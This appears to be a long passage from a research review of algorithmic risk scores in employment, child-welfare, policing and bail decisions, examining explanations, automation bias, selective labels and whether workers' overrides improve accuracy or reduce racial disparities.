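The employment service in the Swiss canton of Fribourg asked caseworkers questions about each new jobseeker after the first meeting, usually two or three weeks after registration. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) explains that the answers covered the person's motivation, self-confidence, salary expectations, job-search efficiency and the quality of their applications. A caseworker can form a view on these things in an interview, but an official database would not normally contain them.

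The canton collected answers for five months before it showed caseworkers any predictions. The developers combined the answers with official records and fitted 12 separate models, divided by age, gender and language region, each with about 250 variables. The models predicted how many days a person would be unemployed. Their average errors ranged from 58 to 93 days, which is large given that the average prediction for jobseekers in the trial that followed was about five months.

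These errors don't measure how much the caseworkers' answers helped. To measure that, the developers would need to fit the same models without the answers and compare the results. For long periods of unemployment, though, the answers could add nothing, because of how the developers handled missing outcomes.

Many jobseekers were still unemployed when the five months ended, so nobody knew how long they would take to find work. The developers instead used the durations of earlier jobseekers with similar official records, but no caseworker had answered the questions about those earlier people. If two 45-year-old electricians had the same work history and were both still unemployed, they would be assigned roughly the same duration even if one was confident and the other discouraged. Confidence would then appear to make no difference in the model.

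The system was meant to identify people at risk of long-term unemployment, so the workers' knowledge was missing where the canton most needed it. A longer collection period would have helped, because an agency has to follow people for at least a year to learn how caseworkers' answers relate to a year of unemployment.

The answers also depend on who gives them. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* cites an earlier study of CANS, the assessment of foster children that Wisconsin requires, in which therapists were more likely than caseworkers to record mental health needs. Therapists have medical training, but they also earn money by treating the needs they record. A caseworker who records a need has to find a service and book the appointments. An employment service would have the same problem if caseworkers had to arrange extra meetings whenever they gave a low rating for motivation.

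### Models that read case notes

The trial county's model does not include the current allegation, which is in the hotline worker's account of the call. Developers could add it by using the categories that hotline workers assign. There are up to 24 of them in the trial county, but the most common, "injurious environment", does little to distinguish between children because it applied to 62 percent of those that Grimon and Mills studied.

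Software can get more detail from the text itself. The hospital's sepsis model used 83 true-or-false factors that recorded whether words such as "fever" or "fall" appeared in a short statement of why the patient had come in. A word search like this would easily go wrong in child protection. For example, it would find "drug use" in "No sign of drug use". A language model would usually handle that sentence correctly because it processes the words in context, but it could not verify that the writer was right.

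Caseworkers' notes are open to doubt because beginners write many of them. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* cites research showing that most caseworkers leave within two years, which is about how long they take to learn the job. One programme director in Wisconsin said that home visits are useful only if caseworkers ask the right questions, and that the agency could hire only new graduates.

Caseworkers' notes also contain judgments about parents, who have no chance to reply. In a risk assessment called WARM, two of the strongest predictors of maltreatment are the parents' cooperation with the agency and the caretaker's stress. A single caseworker rates both without input from the parents. A parent who objects to a rude visitor may get a poor rating for cooperation, and the form doesn't record how the visitor behaved. Free-form notes leave even more room for such impressions than WARM's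 ratings do, and a model that reads the notes would probably reproduce them.

The way agencies keep files creates further problems. Families with a long history have more notes, so an alarming word is more likely to appear somewhere in their file. Staff may also write notes after a decision in order to justify it. A model trained on those notes will look very accurate in tests but do worse in practice, because no such note exists yet when a new report arrives.

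The Wisconsin agency uses notes more cautiously with 7ei. It attaches them to the scores the team gives, so a programme director who notices a decline can read what was happening at the time. The notes explain the scores without determining them, and readers can judge how much of each note to believe.

### Telling knowledge from prejudice

The main objection to building workers' knowledge into the tool is that what workers regard as experience may be prejudice or habit. Experienced people in the same agency can also believe different things. A therapist in Wisconsin explained that children often behave worse when they begin therapy because they are starting to face their trauma. The caseworkers hadn't raised this. If they had designed a model with a rule that worse behaviour always means a worse outlook, it would have counted the early stages of successful therapy as failure.

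An agency can test many proposed rules against past cases. Some workers in Douglas County thought that a death in the family should produce a high score. To test this, someone first has to define the rule exactly, including whose death counts and how recent it must be. If the analysts settle these details after looking at the results, they may pick the version that happens to fit those cases best.

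The analysts can then look at past cases with the same score and compare children who had a recent death in the family with the rest. Suppose that 8 percent of children with a score of 12 were later removed from their homes, but 7 of the 50 with a recent death (14 percent) were. With so few children, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 14 percent figure runs from about 6 to 27 percent, so the rule may add nothing. If the difference holds in a larger sample, the analysts can refit the model with the rule and test whether it predicts better on records they had set aside.

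A rule based on prejudice can pass that test, because staff who have long distrusted a certain kind of family may have removed more children from those families, and the removals will appear to confirm the distrust. The analysts therefore also need an outcome outside the agency's control, such as the hospital records that Grimon and Mills used to check Colorado's scores.

They should also check whose scores the rule would raise, but the records may be too incomplete to show this. In the trial county, race was missing for 29 percent of the children and ethnicity for 34 percent. Records identified only 3.6 percent of the 4,681 children, or about 170, as Black. If the rule treated Black children unfairly, that could easily go unnoticed in such a small group.

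Past outcomes can't settle every proposal. A worker may accept that a ten-year-old prison sentence helps to predict removal and still think it wrong to count it. Refitting the model without the sentence would show how much accuracy the county would lose, and its leaders would then have to decide whether the loss is acceptable. They should make that decision openly, since a change made on moral grounds looks the same in the model as a correction of fact. (Whether individual workers are right when they depart from a score is a separate question, which a later section covers.)

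### What screeners changed in Larimer County

The design of Sibyl shows that workers can strongly influence a display, though this may have little effect on the model. In December 2019, the researchers spent two days watching screeners decide cases without a score. They later held a simulated session and interviews by video.

The screeners changed the tool's language as well as its layout. They were used to the word "factor", so the researchers stopped saying "feature". The researchers also used the labels "risk factors" and "protective factors" instead of "positive" and "negative" contribution. To a data scientist, a positive contribution raises the score, but a screener would take a higher risk as bad news.

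All of these changes were to the display. Zytek and colleagues report no change to the prediction target, the factors or the weights. That was probably reasonable for a project about explanations, but it left complaints about the factors unanswered. Workers elsewhere have had more influence. Grimon and Mills report that workers in the trial county helped design the tool. Allegheny's workers persuaded their county to add the type of allegation.

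Developers have to retrain a model from time to time anyway, and a county could address workers' complaints then. It would need to keep a list of the complaints, have analysts test those that can be settled using past cases, and tell workers which complaints led to changes and why it rejected the others.

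## Whether explanations change trust and decisions

Larimer County's screeners found Sibyl's list of factor contributions helpful in about nine out of ten case analyses, but that doesn't show whether the list leads to better decisions. To test that, researchers have to give every worker the score and show only some of them an explanation. Comparing workers who have a score with workers who have none measures the effect of the score itself. For example, *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) examined how a version of the Catalan justice department's risk tool affects people's predictions of violent reoffending. An agency that already has a score and is choosing what to display beside it needs evidence about the explanation.

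### What counts as an improvement

Appropriate reliance, which means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, is a better goal than more trust. Because some advice is wrong, more trust can mean more mistakes. How much workers trust advice and how often they follow it are easy to measure, but neither shows whether they rely on it appropriately.

In an invented example, a counsellor receives advice on whether each of 100 jobseekers will still be unemployed in a year. The advice is correct for 70 and wrong for 30. The agency tests two explanations of the advice, A and B.

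| | Score alone | Score with explanation A | Score with explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed (out of 70) | 56 | 63 | 63 |
| Wrong advice followed (out of 30) | 12 | 24 | 5 |
| All advice followed | 68 | 87 | 68 |
| Correct final decisions | 74 | 69 | 88 |

With explanation A, the counsellor follows 19 more recommendations than with the score alone, but 12 of those are wrong, so correct decisions fall from 74 to 69. With explanation B, the counsellor follows the same number of recommendations as with the score alone but gets 14 more cases right. A researcher who counted only how often the counsellor followed recommendations would wrongly conclude that A helped and B made no difference.

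Filling in such a table requires knowing which advice was correct. Selective labels make that difficult in child protection, so an employment agency is a better place to test explanations. Even there, the last row gives all mistakes equal weight, although an agency may consider it worse to miss someone who needs help than to help someone who would have managed alone.

### Dutch police officers

In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested explanations on Dutch police officers, using a mock-up of a system the police were developing. In May 2021, four local departments began sending an online survey to about 400 officers with experience of street work. Of the 152 who responded, 124 completed at least one of three scenarios, which produced 294 answers.

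In each scenario, offenders had just fled from a burglary, a cash machine robbery or a stabbing. The officer had to help close off the area by waiting at one of two places, and the system recommended one. The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to learn where they would expect to wait. For instance, cash machine robbers usually escape in fast cars along the motorway, so officers would expect to wait near its entrance.

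The researchers varied two things at random. The system recommended either the expected place or the other one, and it either gave a one-sentence reason or gave none. The officers rated their trust in the recommendation on five questions, each with a scale from 1 to 7. The average ratings were:

| Recommendation | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with officers' judgment | 4.73 | 4.98 |
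| Matches officers' judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted a matching recommendation more than a conflicting one, by an estimated 0.38 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). Giving a reason raised trust by an estimated 0.13 points, but the interval runs from −0.13 to 0.40, so there may have been no effect.

The study could easily have missed a modest effect. Its estimates are so imprecise that a true increase of 0.27 points would fail to reach statistical significance about half the time, and one of 0.38 points about one time in five. Selten and colleagues conclude that prior judgment matters far more than explanations. Their estimates point that way, but the interval for explanations extends slightly above the estimated effect of matching, and the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance.

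The study is even less informative about whether giving a reason helps when the advice is unwelcome, which is when an agency would most want it to help. Trust in conflicting recommendations was 0.25 points higher with a reason, while trust in matching ones hardly differed. The interval for the difference between those two effects runs from −0.37 to 0.89. The researchers had registered hypotheses about this before the experiment but later decided that earlier research gave little basis for a prediction, so they reported the result as exploratory.

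Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 27 percent higher odds of following it. According to the fitted model, an officer with a trust rating of 5 would follow the recommendation about 58 percent of the time, and one with a rating of 5.4 about 60 percent. So even an increase in trust at the top of the interval might change very few choices. The causation may also run the other way, since officers who already wanted to go to a place may have rated the recommendation more generously.

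The officers preferred advice that matched their own judgment, but they still rated conflicting recommendations well above the middle of the scale. It is hard to say how much the recommendations influenced them, because an officer who "followed" a recommendation to wait by the motorway might have gone there anyway. Some officers chose a place without any recommendation and could have served as a comparison, but the researchers left this group out of the analysis because it did not bear on their hypotheses.

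Neither place was the correct answer in these scenarios, so the experiment could not measure whether officers relied on the system appropriately. Their reluctance to trust advice that conflicted with their instincts would have protected them from mistakes if those instincts were good, but kept them from benefiting from the system if its advice was better.

### Job counsellors in Portugal

A field experiment in Portugal's public employment service did record what happened to people afterwards. From October 2019 to June 2020, counsellors in six job centres used a new model to predict which newly registered jobseekers would be out of work for a year or more. The developers trained the model on 95 factors, 89 about the jobseeker and six about the job centre. They used XGBoost, a method based on decision trees that the Colorado developers had tried and rejected.

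Every counsellor saw the predicted probability and a rating of low, medium or high risk. In three centres, 79 counsellors also saw six factors chosen by their SHAP values (the factor contributions described earlier), while the 77 counsellors in the other three centres saw none. A high rating came with the six factors that had raised the risk most, a low rating with the six that had lowered it most, and a medium rating with three of each. Counsellors then kept the model's rating or replaced it with their own, and stated their confidence in the final rating from 1 to 5. In December 2021, the researchers collected data on who had become long-term unemployed.

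*Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021) reports that, on average, the explanations slightly increased counsellors' confidence but had a negligible effect on the quality of their decisions.

An average can hide cases where explanations do harm. In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) examined 5,728 jobseekers whom the model had rated as high risk. Using the centres without explanations, they looked for a factor that the model and the counsellors treated in opposite ways. One regression identified factors associated with a high rating from the model, and another identified factors associated with counsellors raising or lowering that rating. The only clear conflict was over college education, which the model tended to treat as a sign of higher risk, while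 counsellors tended to lower graduates' ratings.

The counsellors and the model could both have been right. Graduates as a group may find work faster, as the counsellors seem to have believed. But the model already included the jobseeker's age, work history and other factors, so the effect of a degree on the score depended on how graduates compared with people whose records were otherwise similar. A graduate who had needed as much help as a non-graduate might well have had some problem that the records didn't show.

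The estimated effect of showing the six factors is the sum of the coefficients that Wan and colleagues published. In the centres without explanations, "listed" means that college education would have been on the list if the counsellor had been shown it.

| High-risk cases | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Change in confidence (1 to 5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| College education not listed, counsellor kept the rating | −2 | −0.01 |
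| College education not listed, counsellor changed it | +2 | +0.10 |
| College education listed, counsellor kept the rating | −7 | +0.17 |
| College education listed, counsellor changed it | −19 | −0.06 |

Across kept and changed ratings combined, accuracy was about 14 points lower with an explanation that listed college education, and between three and four points lower with one that did not. The largest drop was among ratings that counsellors had changed, but their confidence in those ratings hardly fell, so a survey of confidence alone would have missed the harm. When they kept a rating despite the listed degree, they became more confident with no sign of being more accurate.

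These numbers are less certain than they look. The researchers assigned whole job centres to the two groups, and there are only 20 ways to pick three centres out of six. Even if the three centres with explanations had shown the most extreme result of all 20 possible groupings, chance alone would produce that one time in 20. The published analysis reports much smaller probabilities and describes no adjustment for assigning whole centres. Comparing graduates with other jobseekers in the same centres removes general differences between centres, but graduates may still have had worse job prospects near some centres than near others.

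Analysing kept and changed ratings separately is also a problem, because an explanation can affect which ratings a counsellor changes. Ratings changed with an explanation may have been for harder cases than those changed without one. The 14-point estimate avoids this problem, so it is the more reliable figure.

The experiment also overlapped with the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when the usual link between education and unemployment may not have held. Wan and colleagues limit the finding to the period of the experiment and say that counsellors' beliefs could contain useful information that the model lacks. In *Risk Scores for Long-Term Unemployment and the Assignment to Job Search Counseling*, Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024) found that counsellors in Flanders appeared to have valuable private information about jobseekers' prospects. If Portuguese counsellors had been right about graduates,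 a list that drew attention to the degree might have improved their decisions.

Accuracy here also means only that the final rating matched what happened later, so a counsellor who correctly rated someone as high risk, arranged training and got them into work within a year would be counted as wrong.

### How an explanation could make a decision worse

Wan and colleagues propose a mechanism for the drop in accuracy. Suppose a 58-year-old graduate registers at a job centre after leaving a job by mutual agreement, and the model rates her as high risk. A counsellor who sees only the rating will look through her record for reasons and probably notice her age and how her last job ended. The counsellor may also think her degree should help, but it is one consideration among several.

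Now suppose the screen lists college education among the six factors that raised her risk. The counsellor believes that a degree lowers the risk, so this looks like a mistake. Trying to make sense of the conflict takes effort, and the counsellor pays less attention to her age and the other factors. The degree starts to look like the main reason for the rating, when it may have contributed only a little. The counsellor therefore lowers the rating, although the other five factors would have justified the original one.

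The researchers call the mistaken step in this process "causal overattribution". They cite psychological research showing that people give too much causal weight to whatever is most noticeable. But they inferred the counsellors' beliefs from their decisions, without measuring what counsellors looked at or asking for their reasons. They also do not report whether the explanations led counsellors to lower graduates' ratings more often, which would be a simple test of the theory.

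Among cases where the explanation listed college education, or would have if shown, the ratings that counsellors changed were less accurate than those they kept. The gap was about 16 points without explanations and about 28 points with them. When the screen did not mention the degree, counsellors seem to have been better at picking out the graduates who were at lower risk.

An explanation can also affect a worker who agrees with it. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, identified seven factors that most influenced counsellors' final ratings, such as the jobseeker's age and whether they received a social integration subsidy. They then compared cases where at least four of these were among the model's top six factors with cases where none were. These were the average confidence ratings:

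| Overlap with counsellors' own factors | Factors not shown | Factors shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.88 | 3.63 |
| Four or more | 3.73 | 3.77 |

The researchers interpret this as confirmation bias, because counsellors' confidence depended on whether the explanation matched what they already thought. The two effects differ by 0.28 points, but nearly all of that comes from a loss of confidence when nothing matched. A matching list raised confidence by only 0.03 points. The difference also shrank to 0.03 points in a less extreme comparison, between cases with four or more matching factors and cases with two or fewer.

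Confidence rose more clearly in one group of cases. Counsellors tended to raise the model's rating for people with certain characteristics, including non-EU citizenship, coming from a Portuguese-speaking African country, and having left school after ninth grade. When counsellors raised a rating and the screen showed at least two of the factors that typically led them to do so, their confidence was about 0.18 points higher than without an explanation. The model's use of a factor may have looked to them like support for their own opinion, even though they had gone beyond what the model recommended. (A later section discusses whether workers follow advice selectively for particular social groups.)

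Workers often ask why a model's prediction differs from their own. In MIT's *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers*, Kalyan Veeramachaneni, a senior researcher on Sibyl, explains that experts care more about this than about what the model does. The list of factors shown to counsellors in Portugal only partly answered the question, because it included the disputed factor but not the reason it counted. The counsellors also never learned whether their earlier ratings were right, so they had no chance to correct a mistaken belief about graduates. Wan and colleagues reasonably recommend giving counsellors both the possible reasons for such a pattern and feedback on outcomes, but the experiment tested neither.

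In Colorado, the factor most like the college degree is probably old family history, which screening teams already suspect counts too much toward the score. If a list of contributions to a score of 19 began with reports from eight years ago, a team might dismiss the score as based on old events and pay little attention to a recent placement further down. The Portuguese experiment is a good reason to test such a list on decisions with known outcomes before introducing it.

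### When workers accept wrong advice

The Portuguese counsellors' largest losses came when they rejected the model's rating. Explanations can cause the opposite mistake. Selten and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment led by Jasper van der Waa in which explanations persuaded people to follow incorrect recommendations.

An officer who accepts any plausible reason will trust good and bad recommendations equally, and the paper's burglary scenario shows how easily this could happen. The offenders had fled on a scooter with a German number plate. If the system recommended the expected place, it explained that this place lay on the quickest route to Germany. If it recommended the other place, it explained that burglars often flee along quiet roads. Both reasons sound sensible, but at most one of them leads to the right place.

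An explanation helps a worker reject wrong advice only if it contains something the worker can check. An officer in a chase can hardly check the claim that burglars prefer quiet roads, but a team told that a score counts the father's three convictions can easily check this if it knows that he has moved away, or that the convictions belong to another man with the same name. An explanation is therefore most likely to increase reliance on wrong advice when it agrees with what the worker already believes, or when the worker lacks the time or information to test it. Police officers and screening teams often have to hurry, so results from unhurried online experiments may be too optimistic.

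*Will Algorithms Blind People?* (Janssen, Hartog and colleagues, 2020) came closer to measuring how well people detect wrong advice. Participants decided 30 cases based on Dutch asylum and residence permit applications. Some had no computer advice, some had advice from written rules, and some had advice from a machine learning model. Half of the advice was wrong. Those given the rules could read them and see the information they were applied to, while those given the model saw its recommendation and how certain it was.

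Participants with the rules decided an average of 25.8 cases correctly, compared with 24.65 for those with the model. In each condition, 15 pieces of advice were correct and 15 were wrong. So even if participants followed all the correct advice, those with the rules must have rejected at least 10.8 pieces of wrong advice on average, and those with the model at least 9.65. Participants did not follow the advice blindly, though very few decided every case correctly.

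Janssen and colleagues plausibly attribute the rules' advantage to transparency, but the rules and the model also made different kinds of mistakes. The rules failed mostly on exceptions that nobody had written into them, while the model failed partly because of errors in its training data. The rules' mistakes may simply have been easier to notice. To isolate the effect of the explanation, the researchers would have had to give everyone the same advice from the same system and show the reasons to only half of them.

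The participants were also mostly master's students, because the researchers could not recruit enough officials at the Dutch immigration service. The students they called experienced included international students who had applied for a Dutch visa themselves. These students did better in all three conditions, averaging 27.3 correct decisions with the rules, but applying for a visa is very different from having decided hundreds of cases. A real immigration system would also rarely be wrong half the time, and workers may be less alert when they see a mistake in one case in fifty than when they see one in every second case.

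### Recording the worker's own judgment first

Another way to prevent blind reliance is to have workers write down their own decision before they see the score, so they can compare the two. But workers may become attached to a decision once they have recorded it, particularly if a supervisor can see that they changed their minds.

None of the experiments with police officers, job counsellors or students tested this by varying the order. The Portuguese counsellors saw the model's rating before they gave their own. Wan and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 paper that what they treated as the counsellors' judgment therefore combined the counsellors' views with the model's rating.

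Douglas County's screening teams come closest to this procedure because they discussed each report before opening the score. High scores rarely changed their decisions, but no comparison teams saw the score first, so the effect of the order is unknown.

Recording counsellors' first judgments would be useful for evaluation even if it did nothing for the decisions themselves, because an agency that stores only final ratings cannot tell which ones changed after counsellors saw the model's advice. Suppose counsellors change 20 of 100 ratings after seeing the advice, and 12 of the changes correct a mistake while eight introduce one. The advice has produced a net gain of four correct ratings. If an explanation increased the number of changes to 30, with 15 corrections and 15 new mistakes, the advice would have more influence but produce no net gain.

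Testing the order and the explanation together would be fairly simple. An employment agency could randomly assign counsellors to record their own rating before or after seeing the model's, show the factors to half of each group, and check a year later which jobseekers had found work. Assigning individual counsellors rather than whole centres would avoid the problem of having only six centres, as long as colleagues did not compare screens. For a screening team, the extra work could be as little as ticking one box before opening the tool.

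## When workers depart from the score and whether they are right

A Colorado team that screens out a child with a score of 19 may never learn whether it was right, because nobody investigates the family. This problem, known as selective labels, makes such overrides especially hard to evaluate.

In an invented example, 100 children have scores of 18 or more. Workers screen in 80 and screen out 20. Over the next two years, the county removes 32 of the 80 from home. It removes none of the 20, because it never investigates their families. An analyst who only counted removals would conclude that all 20 overrides were correct. But if the workers had picked those 20 children at random, investigations would have led to about eight removals, or perhaps only one if they had picked well. The records are compatible with any number from zero to 20, so if the county had investigated all 100, it could have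 removed anywhere from 32 to 52 percent of them.

Screening in a low-scoring child leaves more evidence of whether the worker was right than screening out a high-scoring one. If workers screen in 50 children whose scores imply a 2 percent chance of removal, and the county removes ten of them, the workers probably noticed something that the score didn't reflect. But nobody knows how many other low-scoring children were in danger when workers screened them out.

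Removal is also a poor test of some overrides. The GroupLens researchers watched a caseworker in Allegheny County handle a report with a score of 20. A judge had told the agency to look into the family after the child's probation hearing, and the family had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times. The caseworker wanted to screen the report out because the child was already in custody and an investigation would not have helped. That override seems sensible even if the prediction was accurate.

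### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County's tool went live in August 2016 and showed workers many wrong scores until the end of 2017. The county eventually discovered that its databases had returned zeros for some factors, which meant the model could treat a family with several earlier reports as if it had none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, compares the scores workers saw with scores recalculated later. It leaves out reports that the law required the county to investigate, since workers had no choice about those.

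The 2022 extension of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* covers 10,946 reports made while the fault lasted. The score on the screen matched the recalculated one for 22 percent of reports, was too low for 53 percent, and was too high for 24 percent. Most of the errors were small, but they often affected the "mandatory screen-in" label, which only a supervisor could override. The label was missing from 1,958 of the 2,849 reports that should have had it, and it appeared on 41 that should not have had it.

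The original study reports how often workers screened in different groups of reports:

| What workers saw | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| Mandatory label, all reports | 66% |
| Mandatory label, shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15, when the correct score was higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15, other reports | About 30% |

Automation bias can cause two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the computer did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person acts on the computer's false alarm. If workers had relied on the score alone, they would have screened in both groups with scores of 11 to 15 at the same rate. Instead, they screened in the underestimated group about twice as often, which suggests that they avoided many errors of omission.

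Workers may not have noticed that the scores were wrong. They could read the family's correct history in the county's records, and they knew what the caller had said, so a worker who never looked at the score could have produced the same pattern. As a group, however, they responded to the tool. Before its launch, they screened in 58 percent of the reports that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards they screened in 71 percent, while the overall screen-in rate stayed at around 45 percent.

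Investigators' findings also support the workers' decisions. Among screened-in reports that showed a score of 11 to 15, the agency accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15 percent of the others. But these figures cover only families that investigators visited, so they can't show how many children in danger the workers screened out.

The fault also did not affect scores at random, because a zero changes a score only if the true value was something else. The 2022 extension therefore compared reports that had the same recalculated score. Workers had about 70 percent higher odds of screening in a report if the displayed score had been too low than if it had been correct. Once screened in, these reports had nearly three times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case. The underestimated families seem to have been at higher risk in ways that even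 the corrected score did not capture. The workers were probably right about them, but the study could not compare families who differed only in the displayed score.

The evidence on errors of commission is much weaker. Workers screened in 57 percent of the reports with a mistaken label, compared with 66 percent of all labelled reports. With only about 41 mistaken labels, the 95 percent confidence interval around 57 percent would run from roughly 42 to 71 percent, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The extension even found signs of automation bias. A mistaken label was associated with more than twice the odds of screening in, although this result did not meet the researchers' strict significance threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.02). Fewer of these reports ended in services.

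Workers may have followed a mistaken label without believing it, because screening out the report meant going to a supervisor. In that case, the remedy would be to make approval easier to get, whereas workers who believed the label would need better training or a better display.

Many of the Allegheny workers also had an advantage that others may lack, because they had learned to decide cases before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made decisions without the tool. An agency with high staff turnover could therefore lose its protection against wrong scores within a few years, even if the tool never changes.

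De-Arteaga and her colleagues were unsure whether an explanation would have helped. A line such as "earlier reports: 0" might have shown the fault to anyone who had read the file, or it might have led a busy worker to think they didn't need to read it.

### Advice that matches a stereotype

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands that tested for automation bias and selective adherence. In the first, 605 people received a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Those told that it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those told that it came from a human expert.

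The second experiment, with 904 people, had the same result. It also varied whether the advice matched a stereotype about the group the person in the case belonged to. Participants followed the advice more often when it matched the stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. Replacing an expert with an algorithm would not remove this kind of prejudice, because the person who receives the advice still decides when to accept it.

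The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants and again found no automation bias, but this time found no selective adherence either. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities' reliance on an algorithm led to discrimination against families. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to such bias. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the general public in their training, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

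The experiments also define automation bias as following a computer more than a human expert, so people who trust both too much would show no bias on this test. A screener who accepts a wrong score because it is on the official form might accept a wrong note from a colleague just as readily.

### Race and a simulated rule

Selective adherence could widen racial gaps if workers accepted high scores for Black families and dismissed them for white ones. To study how workers affected the gap in Allegheny, Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and their colleagues in the GroupLens study compared workers' decisions with a simulated rule that screened in every child with a score of 15 or more. Allegheny never used such a rule, but critics of the tool worried that it might replace workers to save money.

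The rule would have screened in 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children. Workers using the tool screened in 62 and 53 percent, so the gap was nine points instead of 20. The county then told the researchers that it used different data for its own analysis, partly because the code identifying each child contained errors. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the comparison with data the county supplied.

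| Corrected data | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated rule | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The finding about race held in the second analysis, but one about accuracy did not. In the first analysis, the simulated rule was right for 51.0 percent of children and the workers were right for 46.5 percent. In the second, the workers were right for 50.4 percent and the rule for 48.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

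Selective labels would make that comparison doubtful even with perfect data. The researchers counted a decision to screen in as correct if the county removed the child within two years or received another report within two months, and a decision to screen out as correct if neither happened. But when the rule would have screened in a child whom workers screened out, the researchers had to judge the rule by what happened without an investigation, when removal was less likely than if the county had followed the rule.

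The rule's racial gap may differ from the workers' partly because the rule would screen in more children. Cheng and colleagues chose a threshold of 15 partly because the rule would then screen in about as many children as the workers did. In the corrected data, however, the rule would screen in about 59 percent of Black and white children combined, while the workers screened in about 47 percent.

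De-Arteaga and her colleagues made a fairer comparison in their extension by keeping the overall screen-in rate equal. The score alone would have screened in 66 percent of reports involving Black children and 51 percent of other reports, a gap of 15 points. The gap in the workers' decisions was nine points, so workers still reduced the disparity, but by about six points instead of 11. The researchers found no evidence that workers followed the score differently depending on race. Workers seem to have narrowed the gap by using information that the score did not contain.

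The caseworkers' accounts fit this. Several thought the tool gave too-high scores to families who had used many public services, and Black families had more contact with such services. Five caseworkers also said they took into account racial bias in who gets reported. Others said they paid no attention to race, and one supervisor described the smaller gap as "not the intention, just the outcome."

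A narrower gap does not prove that the workers made better decisions. They were right to discount Black families' scores if biased reporting had inflated those scores, but if the scores reflected a real difference in danger, discounting them may have left some Black children without help. The researchers could not tell which was more common without knowing what an investigation would have found in each home.

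The comparison also can't show what workers would have done without the score. In the corrected data, the gap barely changed, from 7.8 points before the tool arrived to 7.1 points afterwards. Rittenhouse and colleagues did estimate the tool's effect, and found that it reduced racial disparities in both screening and home removals. Their analysis of errors suggests that children of both races benefited. In a randomised trial in Colorado, Grimon and Mills also found less racial disproportion in investigations of low-risk children when teams could see the score. Both the score and workers' freedom to depart from it may therefore reduce disparities.

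### Judges who override an algorithm

Evidence from American bail hearings is much less favourable to overrides. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang estimated how well individual judges did when they overrode an algorithm's recommendations. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10 percent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

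Bail decisions have selective labels too, because a court learns how a defendant behaves before trial only if the judge releases them. The researchers addressed this problem by using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 percent of defendants and a lenient judge releases 95 percent. If both receive similar defendants, the lenient judge's cases show roughly what would have happened to many of the people the strict judge detained. The method still requires some extrapolation, because even the most lenient judge detains some defendants.

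The successful judges were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm did not have and less likely to overreact to very noticeable events. Angelova and her colleagues call this evidence suggestive, so it would be too early to select or train judges based on it. It does imply that how often a worker overrides the score is not, by itself, a reliable sign of good judgment.

These results seem to contradict those from Allegheny because the two studies tested different things. The Allegheny workers often had a score that left out part of a family's history, which they could read for themselves. The judges had the much harder task of improving on an algorithm that was working normally. The Allegheny study shows that people can compensate for missing records, but it gives little reason to think they would usually predict the same event better than a correctly calculated score.

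A child protection agency could use the judges' method if it assigned reports to teams at random. Colorado's trial county already has several teams working each morning, so random assignment would be practical there. The method would also require some teams to be consistently stricter than others. The results would describe teams, whose members change from day to day, rather than individual workers.

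### Testing whether a worker knows something extra

An agency can also test whether workers know anything relevant that the model's inputs do not contain. Rohan Alur and colleagues set out such a test in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), which compares people whose inputs to the model are identical.

Two jobseekers with exactly the same recorded age, work history and other factors must get the same score from the model, but a counsellor who has met both might rate one as high risk and the other as low risk. If one has a job a year later and the other does not, a counsellor who knows nothing useful beyond the records is equally likely to have given the high rating to either of them. Only pairs like this, in which both the ratings and the outcomes differ, help show whether the counsellor knows something more.

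Suppose an agency finds 20 informative pairs and the counsellor was right about 15. Under pure chance, the probability of getting at least 15 right is

P = (15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 2.1%.

The numbers in the first bracket count the ways to get exactly 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 pairs right, and 2²⁰ is the number of possible results for 20 pairs. A result this good is unlikely to be luck, so the counsellor probably knows something extra. Twelve correct pairs would be weak evidence, because chance would produce at least that many about 25 percent of the time.

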